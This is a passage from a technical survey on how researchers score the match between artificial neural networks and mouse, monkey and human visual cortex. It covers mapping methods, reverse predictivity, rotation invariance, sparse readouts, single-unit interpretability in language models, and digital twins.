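Matching single units makes sense only if different networks develop similar units. Khosla and Williams tested this on networks trained from different initial weights. They gradually rotated one network's activations, turning each unit into a mixture of the original ones. A rotation keeps the distances between images the same, so RSA based on those distances can't detect it, and neither can ridge regression unless researchers rescale the units. The soft-matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased. Rotation also lowered the score when the two networks had different architectures, so individual units match across networks more closely than chance would produce.

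They then compared four image classifiers with scans of three visual streams in the human brain. With the linear readout, scores barely differed between networks or between streams. With soft matching, the convolutional networks scored higher than the transformers, and the networks matched the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, better than the other two. Many researchers would have expected this, but agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a measure is right.

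*Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* (Anand, Sen and Roy, 2021) uses a more flexible map than linear regression, a neural network trained to predict brain responses from activations. Such a map can compute features that the original network lacks, so a high score is harder to credit to that network. But *Beyond linear regression* (2022) argues that researchers should estimate how complex a map is and choose one that suits their goal, rather than focus on whether it is linear. For example, a curve with three parameters is nonlinear but has far less freedom than a linear readout with 4,096 weights.

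### When a strict map scores too low

Two systems can represent the same features and still match poorly, because they spread the features over their units differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much this lowers the score. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If each unit of a network carries one feature, and a neuron adds up n of them, the best single unit correlates with the neuron at only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. A linear readout could predict the neuron exactly by adding the three units together.

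A linear readout can also predict a neuron imperfectly when the model's units carry every feature the neuron responds to. Suppose one unit carries features 1 and 2, another carries features 3 and 4, and the neuron responds to features 2 and 3. The best single unit correlates with the neuron at 0.5. The best weighted sum reaches only 0.71, because no weighted sum of these units can pick out feature 2 without feature 1.

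Longon and colleagues tried to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They first tested this on pairs of small networks trained on 64 known features. The soft-matching score rose close to 1 when each network had 32 units, but fell when each had eight, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features. Replacing the models' activations with autoencoder features also raised the linear score on scans of human visual cortex, by 13.9% for a ResNet-50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer.

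A low score under a strict map is therefore weak evidence that two systems have different features. The higher linear scores are harder to interpret because an autoencoder is a nonlinear function of the activations, so adding one before the readout effectively loosens the map. Longon and colleagues used autoencoders with random weights to control for the larger number of features, but they acknowledge that a trained autoencoder might construct new features instead of uncovering ones the network already had.

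### The maps that align one animal with another

Thobani and colleagues propose choosing the map by comparing animals with each other. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. If a map can't predict one mouse from another, it is too strict for judging a network, because even a real mouse would fail the test. If it is looser than that prediction requires, the network gets more flexibility than a real mouse would need. For a network that models mouse cortex well, the maps that work between mice should also work between the network and a mouse, in both directions. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* sets a similar standard, in which a model's activity should differ from a brain's no more than individual brains differ from each other.

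Nobody can search through all possible functions, so the researchers compared several known methods and judged each one on two criteria. It should predict responses in the same area of another animal, and it should separate that area from others. They measured separation with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between an animal's responses in one area and other animals' responses in the same area, and b is the same average for responses from other areas. Suppose a strict map gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, so s = 0.11. A looser map might give a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, so s = 0.5. The looser map makes different areas look more alike, but it separates them better because it increases the similarity within each area even more. A strict map can separate areas poorly because responses from the same area in two animals still look dissimilar under it.

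#### Simulated animals

Thobani and colleagues first tested the methods on a population of networks. They trained copies of the contrastive AlexNet with different initial weights and different orders of training images. To make the units more like neurons, they changed the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output, to softplus:

softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

They also added noise that grew with the size of the response. They fitted maps between the copies on 8,000 photographs and tested the maps on 2,000 others.

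Ridge regression predicted the middle layers only moderately well because of the activation function. At every layer, the summed inputs in one copy of the network were close to a linear function of those in another. The activation function then disrupted this relationship, and the weighted sums in the next layer restored it. The researchers call this repeated loss and recovery of alignment "zippering".

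For example, suppose a unit in one copy receives the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four images, and a unit in another copy receives 2, 1, −1 and −2 for the same images. Each list is −1 times the other, so a linear map predicts one from the other perfectly. After softplus is applied to both lists, the best linear map explains only about 85% of the variance.

Softplus loses no information, so a map can undo it. The zippering transform recovers the inputs to one copy's units, applies a fitted linear map to them, and applies softplus to the result. It predicted the other copies much better than ridge regression did. A seven-layer network fitted to a million response patterns did not predict them substantially better, so the zippering transform probably came close to the best prediction possible.

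Zippering also separated the layers better than ridge regression, soft matching or RSA. Soft matching was worse than ridge regression at both prediction and separation. The seven-layer network predicted about as well as zippering but separated the layers less well, because it made different layers look more alike. So a map can be too loose, as the seven-layer network was, or too strict, as soft matching was in this population.

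#### The test on 31 mice

The mouse test used Neuropixels recordings from six areas across 31 mice, with responses to 118 images averaged over 50 showings of each. The researchers predicted each mouse's responses from the pooled neurons of the other mice. The activation function of a real neuron is unknown, so they used an approximate version of zippering that rescales each source neuron's responses to make them less skewed, then fits a regression with an exponential output.

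Soft matching predicted the held-out mice worst, ridge regression did substantially better, and approximate zippering did better still. Soft matching was also the worst at separating the six areas.

Thobani and colleagues then tested how well each mapping method distinguished four candidate models of mouse cortex: the contrastive AlexNet, its softplus version, a ResNet trained on small images and a VGG16 trained on large ones. Stricter maps produced larger differences between the networks' scores when predicting mouse responses from network responses, while looser maps produced larger differences in the opposite direction of prediction. Averaged over both directions, the methods distinguished the networks about equally well.

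They found similar results in human brain scans, where ridge regression was better than soft matching at both prediction and separation. Even sparse regression, a milder restriction than soft matching, did worse than ridge regression at both. They also re-examined the four image classifiers that Khosla and Williams had distinguished with soft matching, and found that ridge regression in both directions distinguished them more clearly.

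#### How far the reply goes

This is the best available answer to the criticism that linear maps are too loose. Critics assumed that a stricter map would predict worse but discriminate better, but soft matching, which is stricter, did worse at both on real mice. It is still unclear whether ridge regression or zippering can identify the right network, because telling V1 from AM is a different problem from telling a correct model of V1 from a wrong one. A model recovery test with each map would address the second problem more directly.

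The mouse recordings also put soft matching at a disadvantage, because matching single neurons works best when each neuron's counterpart is in the sample, and a probe records only a tiny part of each area. But soft matching also did badly in the simulated population, where the researchers could record any unit they wanted, so missing counterparts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The simulated animals differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training images, and real mice may differ in ways that need other maps. The advantage of approximate zippering in mice may also come from the skew of spike counts. A regression designed for skewed data might predict them better even if the neurons' inputs were not linearly related across mice. Finally, the best of a handful of methods is only a candidate for the inter-animal transform class.

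*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that stricter measures separate model families better. On the same test as in *Measuring the Measures*, scores fell from 3.59 for soft matching, the strictest of the three, to 2.96 for rotations and 2.09 for unrestricted linear maps. Stricter measures also separated areas of the human brain better.

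Both teams used scans from the same human dataset, so the difference probably comes from their methods. Wu and colleagues fitted their linear maps without a penalty, while Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression and chose the penalty by cross-validation. Without a penalty, a map with many measurement points and only 1,000 images can overfit badly, which would make two people's brains look less similar than they are. This could explain the disagreement over brain areas, but testing whether it also explains the result for model families would require rerunning that comparison with ridge regression. Until then, soft matching remains a reasonable extra test for distinguishing networks, even though it aligns animals poorly.

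### Predicting the network from the neurons

A forward score measures only how well the network predicts the neurons, however strict the readout is. It doesn't fall if the network also represents many things that the cortex doesn't. Reverse predictivity tests for these extra representations by fitting a readout from the recorded neurons to each of the network's units.

Suppose that a brain area has 100 neurons with independent responses, and that researchers can record all of them without noise and show as many images as they need. Three networks would get these scores, as shares of explained variance:

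| Network | Forward score | Reverse score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 units, each copying a different neuron | 100% | 100% |
| The same 100 units plus 900 unrelated ones | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 units, all copying the same neuron | 1% | 100% |

The forward score can't distinguish the first two networks, even though someone studying the second to learn about the brain area would find that nine in ten of its units had no counterpart there. The reverse score has the opposite weakness, since the third network scores perfectly despite missing 99 neurons.

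Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, applied the test to macaque IT. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. By contrast, one monkey's neurons predicted another's about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique". The number of dimensions in a network's features, its training objective and its robustness to adversarial examples all affected the reverse score.

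*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the model units best predicted from IT were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how accurately humans and macaques tell objects apart. IT neurons that were well predicted from other monkeys' neurons had a similar advantage. The reverse score therefore seems to identify features that primates use, and not just units that are easy to fit by regression.

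What the animal is doing can also affect forward and reverse scores differently. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted IT better when monkeys viewed images passively than when they performed a task, while reverse scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions. So a lower forward score for foraging mice than for mice that only watched photographs wouldn't necessarily mean that the network had more units without a counterpart in the cortex.

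The extra features behind a low reverse score may also still be useful or present in the brain. The neurons come from one area, while a network layer may combine features that the brain represents in several. This is a particular concern in mice, whose visual areas look more like parallel branches than a chain. Researchers could check this by predicting the network's units from the neurons of all six recorded areas together.

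### Too few neurons and too much noise

The main objection to reverse predictivity is that researchers can measure every unit in the network but only a small sample of the neurons. If a brain area and a network had the same 1,000 independent signals, and researchers recorded 168 neurons, each with a different signal, they could predict 168 of the units perfectly and the rest not at all. The reverse score would be 16.8%, even though the match is perfect. The forward score would still be 100%, because all the network's units are available as predictors.

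Real neurons overlap in what they respond to, so a small sample predicts more than it would if each neuron responded to something different. If a few dimensions account for most of the variance in both systems, 168 neurons may be enough to predict most of it.

Noise is also harder to handle in this direction. In a forward test, researchers can use a neuron's reliability to correct for noise in the responses they predict, but in a reverse test the noise is in the predictors. If a neuron's true responses are identical to a unit's but its reliability is 0.3, its recorded responses explain only 30% of the unit's variance. Recording several neurons with the same signal helps, because their noise partly averages out. Thobani and colleagues call correcting for noise in the predictors a major open challenge, and say the small sample of neurons may also be a problem when predicting networks from brains.

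The symmetry between monkeys is only a partial answer. It shows that regression doesn't automatically produce a gap between the two directions, but the samples from both monkeys are limited and noisy, so the scores could be equally low in both directions. It is more useful to compare how well the same neurons predict another monkey's neurons with how well they predict the network's units. If they predict the other monkey's neurons well and the network's units badly, the sample must be good enough to predict at least some visual responses, and the network's units probably differ from the neurons.

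Another control uses a second copy of the network. Researchers would sample as many of its units as they have neurons, add realistic noise, and use them to predict the original network. If these simulated neurons explained 60% of the variance and the real ones explained 12%, sampling and noise could not account for most of the real neurons' shortfall. If both explained about 12%, the low reverse score would give no information about the brain. This control matters more for the Allen mice than for monkeys, because a typical experiment yielded only about 56 recorded units per area.

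### Shaping a network to close the gap

In 2026, researchers tried to reduce the gap between forward and reverse scores by changing how a network learns. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks contrastively and controlled how quickly the variance of one layer fell from one principal component to the next. They assumed that the variance of component i is proportional to

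1 / i^α

and added a penalty during training for differences between the layer's α and a target value. A larger α concentrates the variance in fewer components. They used no neural data in training, then compared the networks with 168 recording sites in macaque IT and 3,200 images.

The reverse score rose from 12% for the ordinary network to 29% for the networks with the largest α. To combine the two directions, the researchers used the harmonic mean:

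combined score = 2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

This rose from about 20% to 31%. The loss in forward score seems to be larger than the modest one Kostousov and colleagues describe. Solving the formula for the forward score with their figures gives about 33% for the networks with the largest α and at least 44% for the ordinary one, even after allowing for rounding. The calculation is approximate because the figures summarise several networks.

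The ordinary network therefore shows the asymmetry, with a forward score several times its reverse score. The reshaped networks show that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better match. Their effective dimensionality fell as α rose, so their activations had less variety that the neurons could fail to predict. At the extreme, a network could get a perfect reverse score by copying one neuron many times. The reshaped networks were far from that extreme, but they became worse at predicting IT.

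The best-predicted fifth of the units changed in a similar way. In the networks with the largest α, IT explained 45% of the variance in these units, but the units explained only 37% of the variance in IT. The combined score kept rising as α passed 1, roughly the value that Stringer and colleagues reported for mouse V1, so matching the V1 spectrum did not maximise the score. The study covered one architecture, one layer and one set of neural recordings.

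High-dimensional layers tend to score well in the forward direction and low-dimensional layers in the backward direction, so reporting both scores makes it harder for a network to look brain-like because of its dimensionality alone. The two scores should be reported separately, since a combined score of 31% could come from two similar scores or from one high and one low.

### Which part of the response a network predicts

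To find out which dimensions of a brain area's response a network recovers, Nakamura and colleagues first divide the repeated showings of each image into two halves and predict the area's responses in one half from its responses in the other. The patterns of activity that they can predict repeatedly form a set of reference dimensions, with more weight on the most reproducible ones. They then predict the same area from a network and check which of these dimensions its predictions include:

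coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

Here u is a reference dimension, and the columns of Q are the independent patterns that the network's predictions can produce. Suppose an area has two neurons, and its main reference dimension is a pattern in which their firing rises and falls together. A network that predicts both neurons changing together has a coverage of 1, one that predicts changes only in the first neuron has 0.5, and one that always predicts opposite changes has 0.

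The team applied this to scans of eight people who had viewed 515 photographs. On average, three dimensions accounted for 88.6% of the weight. Other people's brains covered 96% of the leading dimension and 87% of the first ten, weighted by reproducibility. These coverage figures give a human standard for judging networks.

The researchers then looked at 29 cases in which a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture had nearly equal forward scores. In 23 of them, average coverage differed by more than it usually did between pairs of human brains that predicted equally well. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23. One example was VGG16, whose trained and untrained versions had also tied in Cadena and colleagues' mouse study. The two versions might therefore differ in what they predict in the mouse data, despite the tie.

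The Allen data include 50 showings of each photograph, which would make such an analysis possible in mice, though 118 photographs may be too few to estimate more than the strongest dimensions. Coverage measures whether a network's predictions can vary along a dimension, not how accurate they are along it, so researchers also need the forward score. Nakamura and colleagues warn against treating high coverage as proof that a whole network is brain-like.

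### Choosing the extra measurement

Each measurement suits a different doubt about a high forward score:

| Doubt | Extra measurement | Result that would reduce the doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The readout has more freedom than mice need to match each other | The strictest map that still aligns mice well | The network keeps most of its score and its lead over rivals |
| The network has many features that the cortex lacks | The reverse score | Neurons predict the network's units about as well as they predict another mouse's neurons |
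| The network predicts only part of the repeatable response | A recovery profile | The network covers the same dimensions as other mice do |
| Single units don't resemble single neurons | Soft matching | The score falls when researchers rotate the network's activations |

The recovery profile is the natural first analysis to run on the networks in the Allen studies. It needs no new recordings, and it could show whether the untrained StreamNets, which reached about four fifths of the best score, predict the same part of the response as the trained ones.

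For the Mouse vs. AI competition, a reverse score would be more useful. The hidden recordings average over 5,500 neurons per session, so the number of neurons is much less of a problem than in the Allen data. Noise is a bigger problem, because each response is a single measurement. The organisers could estimate its effect by adding the same amount of noise to a sample of units from a second copy of the winning network. They could then test whether the neurons predict the large network's units as well as the small network's, which the forward difference of 0.0066 doesn't measure.

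## What the score says about internal features and interpretability

Interpretability researchers want to find parts of a network that have a stable meaning and to explain how the network uses them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the original aim of Anthropic's team as, roughly, breaking a network into interpretable components and then describing how they interact to support its behaviour. A component can be a single unit or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of units. If its meaning is stable, a researcher can predict which new inputs will activate it. To show that the network uses the component, the researcher has to change it and check that the output changes as expected.

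Some large teams now have more practical goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey's team now works on problems such as detecting misaligned behaviour that isn't stated in a model's output. This work still requires researchers to know what a pattern of activations means. A neural predictivity score doesn't show that, because the readout can combine thousands of units, none of which needs to mean anything on its own.

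### Rotating a layer leaves the score unchanged

It is possible to prove this for ridge regression. Let F be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per unit. Rotating the layer replaces F with FQ, where Q is a square matrix for which QQᵀ = QᵀQ = I. Each new unit is a mixture of the old ones. For any readout w of the original layer, consider the readout Qᵀw of the rotated layer. Its predictions are

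(FQ)(Qᵀw) = F(QQᵀ)w = Fw

and its penalty is

λ‖Qᵀw‖² = λ wᵀQQᵀw = λ‖w‖²

The predictions and the penalty are the same as before, so every readout of one layer has a matching readout of the other with the same total loss. The best readouts of the two layers must therefore match. The activations for held-out images rotate in the same way, so the predictions for those images, and therefore the score, are also identical. This remains true if researchers choose the penalty strength by cross-validation, because every candidate strength gives the same result for both layers.

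Suppose unit A responds to orientation and unit B to brightness. A rotation replaces them with 0.6A + 0.8B and −0.8A + 0.6B, each of which responds to both orientation and brightness.

| | Original layer | Rotated layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations for one image | 5 and 10 | 11 and 2 |
| Readout weights | 2 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| Prediction | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of squared weights | 5 | 5 |

An engineer could build this rotation into a network and cancel it in the weights of the next layer. The rotated network would give the same output as the original for every image and get the same neural score, but only the original would have a unit for orientation, so a high score can't show whether single units are meaningful.

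The argument also applies to principal-component regression and PLS if researchers don't rescale the units, because the components rotate with the activations. With Conwell and colleagues' sparse random projections, rotation could change the score slightly by chance, because ridge predictions depend only on the dot products between images' activations, which rotation preserves exactly but the projections preserve only approximately.

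Rescaling each unit to the same variance breaks the symmetry. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances of 100 and 1. After rescaling, both have a variance of 1, and ridge regression penalizes them equally. If researchers first rotate the layer by 45 degrees, each new unit has a variance of 50.5, and the two correlate at −0.98. After rescaling, their principal components have variances of 1.98 and 0.02. The penalty shrinks the weaker component much more, so the score can change, but this change comes from the variances and isn't evidence of which version has the more meaningful units.

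A sparse penalty, such as the lasso's, adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. Suppose that one of 100 uncorrelated, equally variable units matches a neuron perfectly, and that a rotation spreads this signal evenly over all 100 units. The readout changes from one weight of 1 to 100 weights of 0.1, which raises the sum of the absolute weights from 1 to 10 but leaves the sum of their squares at 1. A readout limited to five of the rotated units would explain only 5% of the neuron's variance.

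### What this leaves open for directions

Every direction in the original layer has an equivalent in the rotated one. If the combination d tracks orientation in the original layer, Qᵀd gives exactly the same values in the rotated layer. A method that looks for directions can therefore succeed in both layers, and a high ridge score is compatible with a network storing its features as directions.

With few training images, the readout weights for a neuron can't safely be treated as one of the network's own features, even though they also define a direction. Any part of the weights that doesn't affect the predictions for the training images only adds to the penalty, so ridge regression sets it to zero. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of the activation patterns for those images. With 59 training photographs, the readouts for all the neurons lie in a space of at most 59 dimensions, however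 many directions the network uses, and a different set of photographs would give a different space.

The readout also gives no evidence that later layers use the direction. To find out, researchers would have to remove the direction from the activations and measure how the network's output changes.

### Readouts that can use only a few units

Sparse regression depends on how a network divides information among its units, so it can detect differences that ridge regression misses. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026), the study of restricted readouts discussed earlier, used recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1 as the monkeys viewed 450 images of textures and matched noise. For each neuron, the researchers used the lasso on the training images to select a set number of units, from 5 to 1,000, and then fitted a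 ridge readout to those units alone.

Training AlexNet on labels improved its V1 score only modestly over random weights when the readout was ordinary PLS. The difference was much clearer when the readout could use only a few units, and the untrained network narrowed the gap only when the readout could use hundreds. Yerxa and colleagues infer that untrained networks predict neurons by combining many weakly related units, while trained networks have a smaller set of informative ones.

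A linear fit that uses five units is closer to what interpretability researchers want than one that uses a thousand, because five units are easier to study. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used a similar method on language models. It trained probes that could use only a few units, and found some units with a single clear meaning and others that respond to many seemingly unrelated inputs.

A unit that predicts a neuron well can be as hard to explain as the neuron. If both respond to the same odd mixture of textures, the sparse score will be high, but the unit will have no simple description. The lasso can also choose arbitrarily between two units that respond almost identically, so it may select different units for a different set of images.

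The small number of photographs makes this a serious problem in mice. If a layer had 4,096 independent units unrelated to a neuron, the best of them would still correlate with the neuron at nearly 0.5 by chance across 59 training images. Testing on held-out images would show that the prediction was bad, but it wouldn't recover a good unit that the lasso had passed over. A sparse comparison of the mouse networks would be more convincing with the thousands of images in newer datasets.

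### Evidence on single units

Whether a method should favour single units depends on whether networks organise their features that way. Anthropic (2023) argued that units are not a natural choice for humans trying to understand a network, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading them over overlapping combinations of units. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

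In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata attributes the confusing units in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying them. Almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same.

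Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these positive or negative sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation researchers include. Many apparent mixtures of functions made sense once Cammarata traced how they had developed. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

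In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe units in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell text that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions could also activate units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic units.

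In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each unit adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A unit could still have different roles at different times. For example, one unit promotes the word "John" both in a fact about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in an unrelated fact about who wrote one of the Gospels.

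Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether units are useful. Selected units generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

A unit with a clear meaning explains only a small part of a model's computation if that computation needs very many units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described with as few units as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

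In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested, but it shows how much would remain to explain even if every unit had a clear meaning.

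*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

There is now good evidence that many units in language models have describable roles. This evidence comes from studying the units themselves. A rotated copy of the same layer would probably fail these tests but keep its ridge score. If units in vision networks are also natural components, measures that depend on single units, such as sparse regression and soft matching, become more useful for comparing networks with the cortex. However, most of the new evidence is from language models, and InceptionV1 is only one vision network.

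### Digital twins with similar scores and different features

If predicting neurons gave a network brain-like features, the effect should be strongest in digital twins, which researchers train directly on the recordings. A typical twin has a core that all the neurons share and a small readout for each neuron. Training changes the core's features as well as the readouts, unlike in the frozen networks.

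The SENSORIUM competition compared such models on the same mouse data. *Retrospective on the SENSORIUM 2022 competition* (Willeke, Fahey and colleagues, 2023) reports that each mouse saw about 5,000 training images and that the organisers withheld the responses to the test images. The winning model's predictions correlated at 0.600 with the average responses of 7,776 V1 neurons, compared with 0.528 for the organisers' own network and 0.377 for a simple model with one linear filter per neuron. The winners averaged the predictions of several models, which is a common way to raise accuracy but leaves researchers with several networks to explain instead of one.

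The 2023 competition moved from photographs to video. *OmniMouse* later combined recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The model's predictions kept improving with more data, but making the model larger helped less and less. More recordings are therefore likely to make digital twins more accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't show what a twin has learned.

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared eight digital twins of mouse V1, all trained on the same recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The twins differed only in the visual encoder, which turned each video frame into 108 numbers. A recurrent network then combined the encoder's output for five frames into 512 numbers, which a readout used to predict the neurons' next responses. The researchers trained each design three times from different starting points.

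They then froze the twins and trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressions that predict a chosen property of the input from a network's activations. They trained one probe to identify which of eight orientations a grating had, another to detect a faint target, and a third to tell which way a cloud of dots was moving. The twins had not been trained on any of these tasks.

Probes tended to perform better on twins that predicted neurons better. Across the eight designs, the neural score had a correlation of 0.88 with probe performance on contrast detection and 0.79 on orientation. The correlation for motion direction was 0.69 but not statistically significant, and most twins were close to chance on that task. With only eight designs, the estimates are imprecise, and a standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.46 to 0.98 for contrast and 0.19 to 0.96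 for orientation. Twins that predicted neurons better also had flatter eigenspectra, closer to that of mouse V1.

Similar scores still allowed large differences:

| | Original convolutional encoder | SqueezeNet encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural prediction | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Contrast detection | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Orientation accuracy | 0.776 | 0.614 |

The twin with the slightly lower neural score was 16 percentage points better at orientation. That is almost half its lead over the twin with a ShuffleNet encoder, which reached only 0.411. Where the researchers placed the probes may partly explain this. They tested orientation on the encoder's output, but contrast on the output of the recurrent network, which the twin also uses to predict neural activity. Orientation might be easier to read out from the SqueezeNet twin's recurrent network than from its encoder.

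Lima and colleagues also measured the tuning of single units in the encoder. On average, the units were moderately selective for orientation and preferred coarse patterns, broadly like mouse V1 neurons. But the units' orientation selectivity correlated at only 0.31 with the accuracy of the orientation probe. A linear probe can combine many weakly tuned units, so a layer can contain precise information about orientation even if no single unit is a good orientation detector.

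Within this family of twins, a higher neural score is therefore some evidence that simple visual properties are easier to read out. A small difference in score isn't enough to choose between two twins, and the relationship may not hold for frozen networks, whose features developed without neural data.

### When a linear probe succeeds on random features

Even a successful linear probe does not by itself show that a network has learned the feature being probed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a weighted sum of enough random features can represent almost any smooth function of the input. If an object's position is such a function, a linear probe can recover it from enough random features even if the network has learned nothing about position.

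They contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which the chosen properties account for most of the variation in the activations:

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here f(x) is the network's activations for image x, z(x) is the list of properties (such as the positions of objects), and μ is a constant. The remainder, ε, is uncorrelated with the properties and must be small. A probe can succeed even when ε is large, because it only has to find the properties somewhere in the activations.

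The researchers therefore added a reverse test, which predicts the activations from the properties. It resembles the reverse predictivity used for brains, with known properties in place of neurons. The maximum score depends on how the variance of the network's activations is spread across principal components, because r properties can explain at most as much variance as the first r components. If the components have variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1, one property can explain at most 60% of the total. A reverse score of 30% would then be half the maximum.

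A spectral test locates the property-related variance by rescaling the leading principal components to equal variance and measuring how much of each component the properties can predict. A third test trains a probe on images in one visual style and applies it to images in another.

Kutluozen and colleagues first checked their tests in a simulation with two known properties. Probes recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with only about 100 units. With 1,024 units, the properties explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations, compared with 78% after ordinary training and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights. Both trained networks had perfect probe scores, so the scores could not be used to tell them apart.

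They then tested DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, on computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. Each scene came in two visual styles, and the properties were the figures' 12 coordinates.

| Test | Pretrained | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting positions from activations (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Predicting activations from positions (R²) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the reverse ceiling, in one style | 35% | 5% |
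| Components holding 90% of the position-related variance | 17 | 55–59 |
| Probe correlation in the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The random network's probe score depended heavily on the ridge penalty and rose to 0.66 when the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation. The pretrained network was clearly better on every test. It had learned something about position, and its probes still worked to some extent after a change of style. But position explained only about a fifth of the variation in its activations, so the network was far from a linear world model.

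Five other pretrained transformers also beat their random versions on the reverse test. Of the three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the best probe score (R² of 0.914, compared with 0.855 for the smallest) and the lowest reverse score (0.169, compared with 0.257). On two standard sets of synthetic images, pretrained networks had better probe scores than random ones but lower reverse scores. The random networks' activations varied along only a few dimensions on these images, which made them easier to predict. On photographs of faces, the pretrained networks reached 28–36% of the ceiling and the random ones 7–11%.

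### How far the parallel with neurons goes

A readout for a neuron is a linear probe whose target is the neuron's response instead of a chosen property, so the random-feature argument applies to it too. If a neuron responds smoothly to changes in the image, some weighted sum of enough random features will predict its response. This helps explain how untrained networks can reach about four fifths of the best mouse score.

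But the theorem only guarantees that such a weighted sum exists, and researchers still have to find it from the training images. Kutluozen and colleagues had 5,000 training images in each style and exact labels, whereas Nayebi and colleagues had 59 photographs and noisy responses. In Conwell and colleagues' survey, 4,096 random Fourier features failed completely. A good score on mouse data is therefore evidence that a network's features suit the neurons well enough for a readout to learn from few examples. But convolution can provide such features without training, so a good score isn't evidence that the network learned them.

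A researcher also learns less from predicting a neuron's response than from probing for a known feature such as orientation. A successful orientation probe shows at least that orientation is available in the activations, while a successful neural readout shows only that the network contains whatever the neuron responds to. If nobody knows what that is, both the neuron's response and the activations that predict it remain unexplained.

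The reverse test is also harder to interpret with neurons. Researchers know the positions in the synthetic scenes exactly, while recordings are noisy and include only some of an area's neurons. With 56 recorded neurons, the reverse score can't exceed the share of variance along the network's first 56 components. Researchers could correct for the limited number of neurons by reporting the score as a fraction of that ceiling, but they would still need a separate correction for noise.

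### Images designed with a model and tested in mice

Predictive models can help researchers understand neurons even if the models remain hard to interpret. Turishcheva, Fahey and colleagues (2023), in *The Dynamic Sensorium competition for predicting large-scale mouse visual cortex activity*, argue that a "black-box" model lets researchers explore far more images than they could show an animal, then test only the most interesting predictions in living animals. A recording for the 2022 competition had room for 6,000–7,000 image presentations, while a predictive model of the neurons (a "digital twin") can process millions.

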